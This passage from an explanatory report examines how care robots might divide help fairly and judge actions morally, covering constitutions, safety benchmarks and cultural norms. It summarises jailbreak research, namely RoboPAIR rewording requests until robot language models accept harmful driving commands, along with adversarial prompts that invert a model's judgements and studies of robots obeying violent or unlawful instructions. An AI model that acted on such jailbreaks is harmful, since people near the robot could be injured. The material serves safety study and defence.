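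Participants who looked back over a whole round rated unequal help at about 1.6, whether it came early or late, and equal help at 3.48. The researchers had expected late unfairness to lower ratings more because people would remember it better. Participants watched the video just before answering, which may have removed that effect.

Even the people who received extra help tended to call the division unfair, though they were somewhat more forgiving than those who received less. They also felt closer to Nao and trusted its competence more. A manager who asks residents only whether they like the robot could therefore get very positive answers from the ones it favours.

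Trust in Nao's morals also fell after unequal help. But participants marked about 41% of the moral trust questions as not applicable to the robot, so many may have seen the unfairness as a fault in a machine rather than something Nao had done wrong.

### Judging a division from inside and outside

People may judge the same division differently when it affects them. Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, studied robots that divide work rather than dividing help. They wanted the division to be fair and also legible, meaning that a person could tell from the robots' movements which part of the job was theirs.

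They defined fairness in two ways. Under equality of allocation, everyone does the same number of tasks:

fairness for person *i* = −|total tasks / number of teammates − tasks given to *i*|

If three teammates share three tasks, someone who gets one has a fairness score of 0, and someone who gets two has a score of −1. Equality of effort uses the same formula with distance travelled instead of the number of tasks.

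Fifty people watched online videos of simulated teams and chose which ones they would rather join. In a cooking game, 77% of choices favoured teams that gave everyone an equal number of tasks. In a game about reaching targets, 47% favoured teams in which everyone travelled equally far, which was not clearly different from 50%.

Eleven other people then cleared tennis balls off a table with two real robot arms, and they preferred the fair teams under both definitions. Habibian and Losey suggest that fairness matters more to people who are taking part than to people who are watching. That is plausible, but the fair teams also gave the participant less work, assigning the nearest ball instead of the farthest, or one ball instead of two. People who didn't care about fairness would have made the same choice to save effort.

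Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, found a sharper disagreement. In their virtual bakery, a simulated robot decided which of two teammates would decorate which cookies. Their first version of fairness equalized how much each teammate contributed through tasks they were good at. Earlier research had found that this matched the judgement of people viewing a team from outside, as a supervisor would. Chang and colleagues tested it on six people who were part of the team and predicted that they would rate the division 7 out of 7, but the average rating was 3.33.

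A division between two people that looks balanced to an observer looks to the more capable teammate as if the robot is taking away work they do well. Chang and colleagues suggest that their participants wanted opportunities in proportion to their ability and did not try to view the division as a supervisor would.

The researchers therefore designed a new metric, fair-equity, based on the psychologist J. Stacy Adams's theory that people compare what they get out of a job with what they put in:

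fair-equity = (outcomes / inputs for one person) − (outcomes / inputs for the other)

A person's outcomes are the number of tasks of each type they receive times how much they like that type, summed over all types. Their inputs are the sum of their abilities at the different tasks. A fair-equity score of zero means the division is perfectly fair. If one teammate's abilities add up to 1.2 and the other's to 0.8, the first should get one and a half times as much enjoyable work. The robot's overall score for a division weighted fair-equity at 0.3 and efficiency at 0.7.

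Seven people compared this robot with one that considered only efficiency. They rated it higher for respecting preferences, at 5.14 against 3.71, but almost the same for overall fairness, at 5.00 against 4.86. Teams made fewer cookies with it, 14.5 on average instead of 16.3. Four of the participants were asked which robot they would rather work with again, and two chose each.

With so few people, these averages could easily be due to chance. Every participant in this second test was also paired with a less capable teammate, which was a computer program they believed to be a person. Nobody has therefore asked less capable people, who have the most to lose from a rule that rewards ability, what they think of it.

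Fair-equity would be a poor rule for a care ward. Suppose a programmer used it to divide the robot's eight visits and counted what residents can do for themselves as their inputs, scored at 0.9 for Mr Hale and 0.3 for Mrs Lind. If both liked the visits equally, the fairest division under this rule would be six visits for Mr Hale, who needs three, and two for Mrs Lind, who needs nine.

The contrast between observers and participants is still useful to a home. Managers and relatives who look through the robot's records are observers, while the residents who wait for its help are participants. If a schedule looks balanced in the records, the home should also ask the residents what they think of it before adopting it.

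### Whether blame should count

Under the rules so far, it makes no difference whether people brought their trouble on themselves. In everyday moral judgement, this can matter more than the number of people helped. For *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) asked people about a boating accident. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the pair.

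A robot that minimizes total harm would save the pair. In a Finnish public survey with about 19,000 responses to each question, people rated the acceptability of saving the pair at 2.94 out of 7 and saving the fisherman at 6.32. When the crash was a pure accident, they rated saving the pair slightly higher, at 5.10 compared with 4.93 for saving the fisherman. Anyone who visited a broadcaster's website could take the survey, so it isn't necessarily representative despite its size.

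More controlled experiments supported the main finding. In the first, 216 Finnish-speaking adults rated the robot's decision about one point higher when it saved the fisherman. For the human lifeguard, the difference was small and not statistically significant. In later experiments with English-speaking and Czech participants, people also preferred human lifeguards to save the innocent. They judged the robot more harshly than the human for saving one drunk fisherman and leaving two sober boaters to drown, a choice that was wrong by either standard.

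When everyone in the water was drunk, people still preferred the lifeguard to save two rather than one. Sundvall and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that people mainly wanted to protect the innocent rather than punish the guilty.

On the ward, a rule like this might put Mr Hale behind Mrs Lind if he became breathless after refusing his diuretic and she fell through no fault of her own. But the boaters endangered somebody else, while Mr Hale risked only his own health, which he had a right to do. The survey participants also knew for certain who was to blame, but a robot that found Mr Hale short of breath would have to guess whether the cause was the missed tablet, his heart or the wrong dose. If the robot made him wait longer because he had refused, he would have a strong reason never to refuse again.

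A home could reasonably forbid the robot to consider blame, even if most people would approve of it doing so. The home should still expect complaints when the robot first helps a resident who hurt himself in a fight he started, and then the person he hit.

### Telling people which rule applies

Because reasonable people disagree about these rules, Ng (2026) proposes in *Designing for Disagreement* that robots should work from a short menu of approved ones, such as most urgent need first, order of arrival, or vulnerable people first. On the ward at nine o'clock, these three rules could send the robot to Mrs Lind, Mr Hale, and a neighbour with dementia who hasn't rung, respectively.

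The organisation that uses the robot draws up the menu of rules and excludes discriminatory ones. Authorised staff then choose one rule for a particular shift or place. Ng's example is a guide robot in a busy station, where staff have chosen the rule that urgent needs come first. A tourist asks for directions just as a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot helps the distressed person, tells the tourist which rule it is following, and promises to come back next. The tourist can challenge that decision and ask for a member of staff, but can't change the rule for everyone.

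A robot with no explicit rule for dividing its help will still favour somebody. For instance, language models steering a robot consistently gave a task to the same one of two office workers in tests by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*.

Ng has not tested the proposal on users, and the Tetris players' comments suggest that people can understand a rule and still resent it. On a ward, the robot should also avoid disclosing patients' health information in its announcements. It can tell Mr Hale, "Someone needs urgent help, and I'll come to you next," without saying that Mrs Lind has fallen.

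Ng acknowledges that some people will find it harder than others to challenge the robot's decisions. A resident with advanced dementia may not understand that the robot has postponed helping her, let alone object. The proposed system would log every postponement and challenge for later review. The home should therefore check how long each resident waited, including those who never complained.

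## Using language models to judge a robot's actions

A formula or a learned rule covers only the considerations that somebody put into it. If nobody gave the ward robot a way to represent Mr Hale's coat, it can't work out that he is refusing his diuretic because he is going out. A language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict words, can often make that connection because people have written so much about coats, outings and inconvenient medicines. Researchers first used these models to derive moral scores from text instead of setting them by hand. More recently, robot developers have used them to check proposed actions against written rules.

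### A moral direction in text

A language model turns a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that gives the sentence a position in a space with many dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings end up close together. In 2019, Jentzsch and colleagues used this to score actions. They put an action into a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and measured whether the question was closer to "Yes, I should" or to "No, I should not":

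score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They averaged the result over ten questions, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?".

In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a version of Google's language model BERT and then found a more direct one. They put several dozen verbs into the questions and looked for the direction in which the resulting vectors differed most. Welcoming and smiling were at one end, and slaughtering and destroying at the other, so they took this to be the moral direction. They scored each action by its position along this direction, with negative numbers for good actions and positive numbers for bad ones.

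"Kill people" scored 8.95 and "kill time" scored −2.32, where higher is worse, so the score depends on more than the word "kill". But "travel to Germany" scored worse (3.00) than "lie to a friend" (2.34). The researchers suggest this may be due to historical material in Wikipedia, the main source of BERT's training text. If so, the score reflects what people have written about Germany's past, not whether the trip would hurt anyone. "Kill time" also scored better than "help old people" (−1.79), which would be a problem for a care robot that used these scores to choose its actions.

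Schramowski and colleagues compared moral scores from BERT and an earlier model with a measure of how strongly each verb is associated with pleasant or unpleasant words. The correlation was 0.88 for BERT and 0.73 for the earlier model, which they took as evidence that BERT's scores were better. The measure also comes from text, so a high correlation can't show that the scores match what people think.

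### What questionnaires revealed about Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model it had trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. A user could type in a description of a situation and get back a rating of 1 (good), 0 (neutral) or −1 (bad), with a short comment such as "It's expected".

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. The answers resembled the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who had probably supplied most of the training judgements. Delphi consistently rejected harming one person for the greater good, so the researchers expected it to reject diverting the runaway trolley, but it returned "It's ok". It did reject pushing the man off the bridge, perhaps because "push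 him" sounds more violent.

Delphi also rated 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Small changes in wording could produce contradictions. Delphi rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the statement that such an action may be wrong. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that they used questionnaires written for humans, and that other wordings might have given different results. They point out that knowing that 70% of people approve of an action is not enough to determine what a machine should do.

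Text can also help a robot learn one person's values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked people to rate 50 actions and had language models judge how similar the actions were to each other. A simulated agent then chose repeatedly from ten of the actions at a time and received feedback based on the ratings. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to those of humans took fewer bad actions while learning. If Mrs Lind objected to the robot opening her drawer, a robot with a good sense of similarity would also avoid reading her letters, so she wouldn't have to object to each intrusion. Wynn and colleagues show mathematically that misjudging how similar a new action is to familiar ones does more damage than the same error in comparing familiar actions with each other.

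### Writing a constitution for a robot

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model controlling a robot must apply to its actions. Developers put the list at the start of the model's instructions. They can write it by hand, but Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used Google's models to generate most of theirs for *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

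Researchers started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model that processes both images and text suggested adding something dangerous to a photograph, and an image generator made the change. The first model then described several situations the new picture might show, proposed good and bad instructions for a robot in each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. One picture with an added chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

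This produces thousands of rules, many of them repetitive. A program adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. Another program can then amend each rule by repeatedly having a language model invent a case in which the rule gives a bad result and rewrite the rule to handle that case. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could prevent it from performing life-saving surgery. The amended law instead requires the robot to minimize harm.

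On the ward, the rule might start as "I should remind residents to take their medicine". The model could propose Mr Hale's case and add "unless a competent resident has refused", then propose a case of three missed doses of a heart drug and add that the robot should tell the nurse. GenEth also develops its principles from difficult cases, but an ethicist judges those cases, whereas here the model both invents and judges them.

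Amendments helped some constitutions and harmed others. Sermanet and colleagues measured how often a language model's verdicts based on each constitution matched human judgements, averaging over ordinary tests and tests in which they told the model to act as an adversary. Five rounds of amendments raised agreement for one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but made the constitution 11 times as long. Ten rounds lowered agreement for Asimov's three laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

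The researchers want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it. The reviewers would have to look for conflicts between rules as well as bad rules. For example, one generated constitution requires the robot always to put people's safety and well-being first, and also to get consent before doing anything. If Mr Hale refuses a heart drug, the first rule might support another reminder and the second might forbid it. The constitution doesn't rank the two rules, so that decision is left to the model.

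### Checking an action against the rules

To check an action, the robot sends a model the constitution, a camera image, a description of the situation and the proposed instruction. The model outputs true or false for whether the instruction violates the constitution, along with a reason, the relevant rule and a safer instruction.

Sermanet and colleagues also calculated a violation score from the probability the model assigned to "true". In a live video test, using a knife on a banana scored 0%, while using it on a hand scored 92%. The output for the hand cited rule 29, which forbids harming living things. In other trials, the model rejected cutting a banana on the grounds that bananas are fragile, and cutting an egg on the grounds that the egg was a living thing.

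A violation score measures the model's confidence that an action breaks a rule, not how bad the action is. The model might assign a 99% probability that taking Mr Hale's cup without asking breaks a rule, and only 60% that leaving Mrs Lind does, because it is unclear whether she has fallen. A robot that chose the action with the lowest violation score would leave Mrs Lind. The score is more useful for deciding when to ask a human.

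The check can also run on a separate model, so that someone who tricks the robot's main model doesn't automatically get past its safeguards. Sermanet and colleagues proposed an independent "safety brain" but did not build the full system. *LEASH* (2026) presents a safety layer that developers can add to nearly any robot controlled by an AI agent. Its planner and three checkpoints share a safety policy, which keeps them consistent, but if the policy omits a resident's right to refuse, all four will probably miss it.

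### The ASIMOV benchmark

The same 2025 study introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models can recognize dangerous or otherwise undesirable actions. Its questions come from the edited photographs, hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas, including some from science fiction. The researchers compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the adversarial test, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey any constitution strictly.

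| Constitution | Length in characters | Matches human judgements, normal test | Matches human judgements, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Short "good person" rules, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules based on photographs, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

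The study's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two results in the last row. In the normal test, that constitution improved the result by only about four percentage points over having none, and the short "good person" rules did slightly better. Long constitutions mainly helped when the model's moral judgments had been reversed. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" still works then, because the model can apply it without judging what is good.

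Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers picked the best of 339 constitutions using the same test questions. They also changed the question when there was no constitution, asking whether the instruction was undesirable, and acknowledge that this put the model at a disadvantage.

The second version of the benchmark focuses on physical injury. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with limits on what a robot can do. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then predict how telling the grandmother would change the risk.

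On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios. They were worse at predicting the effects of actions, which is more important for choosing what a robot should do. The best model judged an action's effect on the risk correctly 74% of the time, and the best score for judging the severity that remained after the action was 66%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognizing risks was 40% lower with videos than with text. When models were asked to point to objects that a robot could handle within its limits, their answers violated those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

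Training helped with those limits. Jindal and colleagues trained a robot model on 200 examples of listing every object in a picture and checking each one against the limit before answering. It then violated the limits less often than any of the major models they tested.

Five people labelled each written scenario in the benchmark, and the researchers removed those on which the labellers disagreed too much. This is sensible for a test of whether a pill is poisonous, but it makes the benchmark less informative about moral disagreements, such as when one nurse would remind Mr Hale again and another would leave him alone.

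### Robot models in 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's actions and passes the movements to other software, on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it outperformed its predecessor and other leading models on two safety benchmarks. One tests whether a model follows physical safety limits, and the other whether it detects people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists the scores:

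| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The previous robotics model, which had been on sale for only a few months, did much worse than the two general-purpose models. A care home therefore shouldn't assume that a model is safer because its developer built it for robots.

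Google also introduced a third version of its benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests to the software that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking for help is close to what the ward robot should do when it can't tell whether Mr Hale has understood the question.

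*ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour without establishing what a specific robot is authorized to do at a specific site. A model could pass every test and still lack the information that only the nurse on this ward may decide to call a doctor. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, such as healthcare, so the ward robot couldn't currently use ER 2 for its medicine round.

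### Discrimination and harmful instructions

A model that recognizes injuries well can still treat people unfairly. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models on tasks such as deciding how close a robot should come to a person, what facial expression it should show, whom it should rescue and how it should help at home. It found a risk that robots would discriminate against people and carry out violent or unlawful instructions. It also describes an earlier study in which a robot's software identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races.

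Discrimination of this kind would be hard to find by inspecting the ward robot's code. An auditor could find a lower weight that a programmer had given one group of residents, but to test a language model, the home would have to describe the same situation to it many times, changing only the resident's name, nationality or disability, and compare the answers.

Harmful instructions are easier to test. In 2024, Robey and colleagues built RoboPAIR, a program that keeps rewording a request until a robot's language model accepts it. Sermanet and colleagues report that it succeeded every time against the models it attacked. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second model to check seven dangerous driving commands from RoboPAIR, such as one to hit a pedestrian. Gemini caught five of the seven without a constitution and all seven with some constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution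 when it had to reason step by step and the instructions warned it not to treat the situation as fictional.

All seven commands were harmful, so a checker that rejected everything would also have got a perfect score. On the ward, such a checker would stop the robot from bringing patients their tablets. A useful test needs both harmless instructions that sound dangerous and dangerous ones that sound harmless. Even a good checker would miss some attacks. If someone hides a bomb in a cake and asks the robot to deliver it, the instruction and the picture may both look innocent.

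New tests of how newer models respond to unsafe instructions include ASIMOV-Agentic and RoboRisk, a benchmark that *LEASH* introduces for robots controlled by AI agents. But the three safety tests that Google describes for ER 2 cover physical limits, nearby people and the handling of unsafe or uncertain tasks. None compares how the model treats different groups, so its high scores are no evidence that it would treat every resident on the ward equally.

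### Comparison with explicit formulas

A language model's main advantage is that it can respond to situations nobody planned for. Pontier and Hoorn's formula needs someone to score each action, and GenEth can't consider a feature until an ethicist has named it. A language model can respond to a coat, a visiting daughter or a smell of gas without a separate variable for each. However, it always gives some answer, even if the situation is unlike anything in its training text, whereas a formula with a missing input can stop and report the problem.

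Formulas are more consistent than language models because the same numbers always give the same result, but this advantage is smaller if two nurses would put different numbers on the same refusal. A language model's verdict can change with the wording of the description, as Delphi's did, or with an update. Delphi's comment on abortion changed from "It's murder" to "It's acceptable" between versions. The same constitution can also affect models differently. On ASIMOV's injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. A home could have the robot ask each question in several wordings and message the nurse if the answers differed, though this would take longer. The home would also need to repeat its tests after every update.

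When a language model cites a rule from a constitution to explain its verdict, that citation is also generated text, and the model might have given the same verdict without the rule. Engineers can test this by deleting the rule and asking again. With a weighted sum or a GenEth principle, they can look up the number or clause that decided the verdict.

Formulas are also much faster. A computer can add up a few products almost instantly, whereas a language model has to process the whole constitution. The longest one in the table is about 50,000 words, and Sermanet and colleagues warn that including it causes long delays. Smaller models that can run on the robot itself respond faster, but Jindal and colleagues found that they generally judged risks less accurately. A few seconds' delay doesn't matter while the robot considers Mr Hale's refusal, but it does if Mrs Lind steps in front of the robot.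 *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) therefore describes separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions.

The ward robot could combine the two approaches. A language model could extract from Mr Hale's speech that he has refused his diuretic, is going out and will take it at two o'clock. Ordinary software could then apply the fixed parts of the decision, such as the nurse's record that he is competent, the limit on reminders and the running total of help each resident has had. Engineers could check the decision without trusting the model's moral judgement, but the decision would still depend on the model recognising speech correctly. If it mistook "I've had it" for "I hate it", the software would apply its rules correctly but treat Mr Hale as refusing a drug he said he had taken.

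## Adapting to moral norms that differ between cultures

So far, the ward robot has treated Mr Hale's refusal as his own decision, but on many Chinese palliative care wards, staff would expect his family to have the final say. A robot that moves between countries, or serves people from several countries on one corridor, can encounter three kinds of difference. People may hold different norms about, for example, who decides on a patient's treatment. They may share norms but rank them differently, so that respect for older people matters more in one place than in another. They may also expect things of a robot that they don't expect of a nurse. Such differences can occur within a country too, and even two wards in one hospital can react differently to the same delivery robot.

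### Who makes the decision

For *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, Zhao, Birchley and Huxtable (2025) interviewed 35 doctors, nurses, social workers and volunteers in palliative care in eastern China. All of them tended to put the family's decision first, even when the patient disagreed. One doctor recalled that a 97-year-old man had said, after a lung infection, that he did not want intensive care or a breathing tube. About a month later his condition worsened, and his son insisted on doing everything possible. Staff put in a breathing tube, took it out, put it in again and later cut an opening in the man's windpipe. The man died shortly afterwards.

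The staff found such cases hard, but they didn't think it was wrong for families to lead. Yet the only ethical framework they named was Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, which Chinese medical courses teach. Of the four, the staff most stressed respect for the patient's autonomy. They coped by holding family meetings, in which patients could choose as long as the family approved. The interviews were with staff about dying patients, so they don't show what patients wanted or how a family would react to one missed dose of a diuretic.

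The contrast with the West is easy to exaggerate. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* cites the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that Westerners are individualists only in theory, because they too usually make medical decisions with relatives and friends. The clearer difference is that many Asian health systems formally recognise the family's role.

### Ranking the same norms differently

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of how people rank moral considerations for machines. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that was about to crash and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences worldwide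 were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how strongly their visitors held each preference. The "Western" cluster contained North America and much of Europe. Visitors from the "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those from the "Southern" cluster, which covered Latin America, France and some places with French influence, had a stronger one, and also favoured women and physically fit people more. Visitors from individualistic countries cared more about saving the greater number.

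Awad and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and some countries supplied barely a hundred people while one supplied 448,125. The site also presented everyone's age and fate as certain, which would be impossible for a real car to determine. However, the clusters roughly match cultural groupings found in earlier surveys, and they stayed the same among people who used the pictures without reading the descriptions.

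The format is another problem, because visitors had to pick one group and could not say that age should not count. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had taken that position in 2017, when it prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age. A care home would have good reason to agree, because a ward robot that adopted the worldwide preference would go to a resident of 70 before one of 90.

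The clusters are also too broad to use for setting the robot's weights. Japan and Saudi Arabia are in the same cluster, but a resident from Osaka and a resident from Riyadh may want different care.

### What people expect of a robot

In 2015, Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues compared people's moral judgements of robots and humans in two online experiments with 316 participants. In a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine, a repairman or a repair robot could divert a runaway train, saving four miners but killing a fifth. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so.

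All the participants were American. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tested whether the result would hold in Japan. They first gave the story to 503 Japanese adults, who also blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. To compare the two countries directly, they then gave 786 Japanese students and 499 American online workers a harsher version, in which the agent could save the four only by opening a chute that would drop another worker to his death.

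| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement | 18.7% | 25.1% |
| Would permit the robot to open the chute | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Would permit a human to open it | 39.7% | 56.8% |

The people in the first row said, for example, that it was just a robot or that its designers were to blame. The Japanese participants were less likely to give such answers. They also gave the robot more licence than the human, whereas the Americans made no clear distinction between the two. The Americans assigned more blame overall.

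Participants blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, and this gap did not differ detectably between the countries. Across both countries, the robot got 23.7 points of blame for leaving the chute closed and the human got 14.3. They got about the same for opening it (42.4 and 41.2). In the American group alone, the gap was too small to rule out chance, although it had appeared in earlier American studies. The Japanese students were about 16 years younger on average than the Americans, so age could explain some of the differences in the table.

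Participants still blamed the robot far more for opening the chute than for leaving it closed, so the results don't show that people want bolder robots. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people may simply go easier on a human who does nothing, because they can imagine how hard the choice was. The robot's appearance may also matter. In *Which robot am I thinking about?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) found that people who read such stories picture a mechanical robot. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* reports that people blame a humanoid robot in the same pattern as they blame a person.

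If Mr Hale became breathless after the robot accepted his refusal, his relatives might blame the robot more than they would blame a nurse for doing the same, but none of these experiments tested such an ordinary situation.

### The morals that language models pick up

A language model used on a ward has moral assumptions that come from its training text. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or question a doctor. The requests were presented as coming from users in ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and Jeripity Venkata compared these ratings with answers from people in those countries to the World Values Survey, a large international poll.

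On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, however, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this reversal to outdated stereotypes in the training text.

A simpler possible explanation is that the models gave everyone much the same advice. Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries (4.07) and Nigeria the least (1.94). Uniform advice rated 3.7 would be 1.8 points too individualist for Nigeria and 0.4 points too group-minded for Japan, close to what the study found. But the models put the group first more often when users named their country, so stereotypes may still have played a part. The overall gap is hard to interpret because the survey questions only roughly match the dilemmas. For example, the study used attitudes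 to divorce as a substitute for attitudes to arranged marriage.

The language of the conversation matters too. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Switching to Hindi therefore changed the models' answers without bringing them closer to what Hindi speakers think. The reasons varied less than the verdicts, as the best-performing model's explanations mainly weighed consequences in five of the six languages.

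Another reason to leave the decision to ordinary software is that two residents who refuse the same tablet for the same reason might otherwise be treated differently because one of them spoke Hindi.

### Changing a weight or changing a score

An obvious way to adapt a moral score is to give each place its own weights. This works if people differ only about how much each consideration matters, but it works badly if they disagree about what a consideration means.

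Suppose Mr Zhou, a lucid resident who grew up in Shanghai, refuses the same diuretic as Mr Hale, but his daughter wants him to take it. Pontier and Hoorn's formula keeps its weights of 1, 0.74 and 0.52, and the dose gets the same scores for non-maleficence and beneficence as Mr Hale's. The autonomy scores depend on whether the decision belongs to Mr Zhou or to his family.

| Who decides | Option | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Total |
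|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Zhou | Accept the refusal | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | **0.75** |
| Mr Zhou | Remind him again | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| His family | Accept the refusal | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.75 |
| His family | Remind him again | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **1.25** |

The formula, the weights and the medical facts are the same in all four rows, but the verdict reverses. A programmer could get the same reversal by keeping the patient-centred scores and cutting autonomy's weight below about 0.34. But that would misrepresent the family's view, because they don't consider autonomy unimportant. It would also make the robot press Mr Zhou even if his daughter agreed with him.

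Pontier and Hoorn's override becomes dangerous if the family decides, because the extra 2 points then go to reminding Mr Zhou again, and a rule designed to protect him protects his daughter's wishes. Where the law lets competent adults refuse treatment, the home can't use the family scores to overrule him, whatever his relatives expect.

Designers would still face the choice if they handed the question to a language model. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models favoured autonomy when the prompt named the patient as the decision-maker, the patient's welfare when it named clinicians, and justice when it named a committee. Whoever writes "the family decides" into the robot's instructions may therefore be deciding the outcome without realising it.

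### Learning norms from local people

Instead of setting the weights themselves, designers could ask the people the robot will live among. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others do too. The robot stores each norm as a list of five items:

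N = ⟨S, C, A, D<sub>f</sub>, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D<sub>f</sub> is the norm's force, which ranges from −1 for the strictest prohibition, through 0 for something merely permitted, to +1 for the strictest requirement. P is how widely people obey the norm. Force distinguishes norms from habits such as taking milk in coffee, which many people do but don't demand of one another.

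To see how such norms could be collected, Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a beach, and gave them a minute to list what people are supposed to do or not allowed to do there. They compared the ten most common answers for each of eight places and found that 87.5% of the requirements came up for only one place, compared with 46% of the prohibitions. In a second experiment, over 90% of people recognised the requirements that belonged to a place, but they also accepted about half of those borrowed from other places.

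These results, along with training manuals and interviews, would supply a starting set of norms. The robot would then play a game in which it proposes a plan and local people correct it. They might tell it that it has mistaken the context, missed a norm or given one the wrong force. For example, it might start with a norm of quiet in patients' rooms and learn that it should still announce itself when it brings medicine.

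The robot chooses the plan that violates its norms least, and saving time is one of those norms. Suppose that telling a daughter about her father's refusal has a force of −0.8 in one home and +0.6 in another. Saving time has a force of 0.3 in both, and calling her takes time. In the first home, calling has a violation score of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and not calling has a score of 0, so the robot doesn't call. In the second, calling scores 0.3 and not calling scores 0.6, so the robot calls.

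Malle and colleagues had not fully tested the method when they published it, and their experiments compared places rather than cultures. Like other robots that learn from people, this one could also pick up bad habits, such as pressuring residents who refuse. The home would therefore have to think carefully about whether staff, residents or relatives play the game.

### A culture-aware robot in care homes

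CARESSES, a project in England and Japan, put a culture-aware robot into care homes. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of Pepper, a talking humanoid robot. The full version started with a profile of English, Indian or Japanese culture. It might wave to an English resident and bring up football or the Second World War. The limited version had no profile, so it might bow to the same resident and ask whether he liked sumo wrestling.

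In the second week, both versions adjusted to what the resident had told them. The full version also generalised, so if a resident said he liked sumo, it inferred that he might like other parts of Japanese culture.

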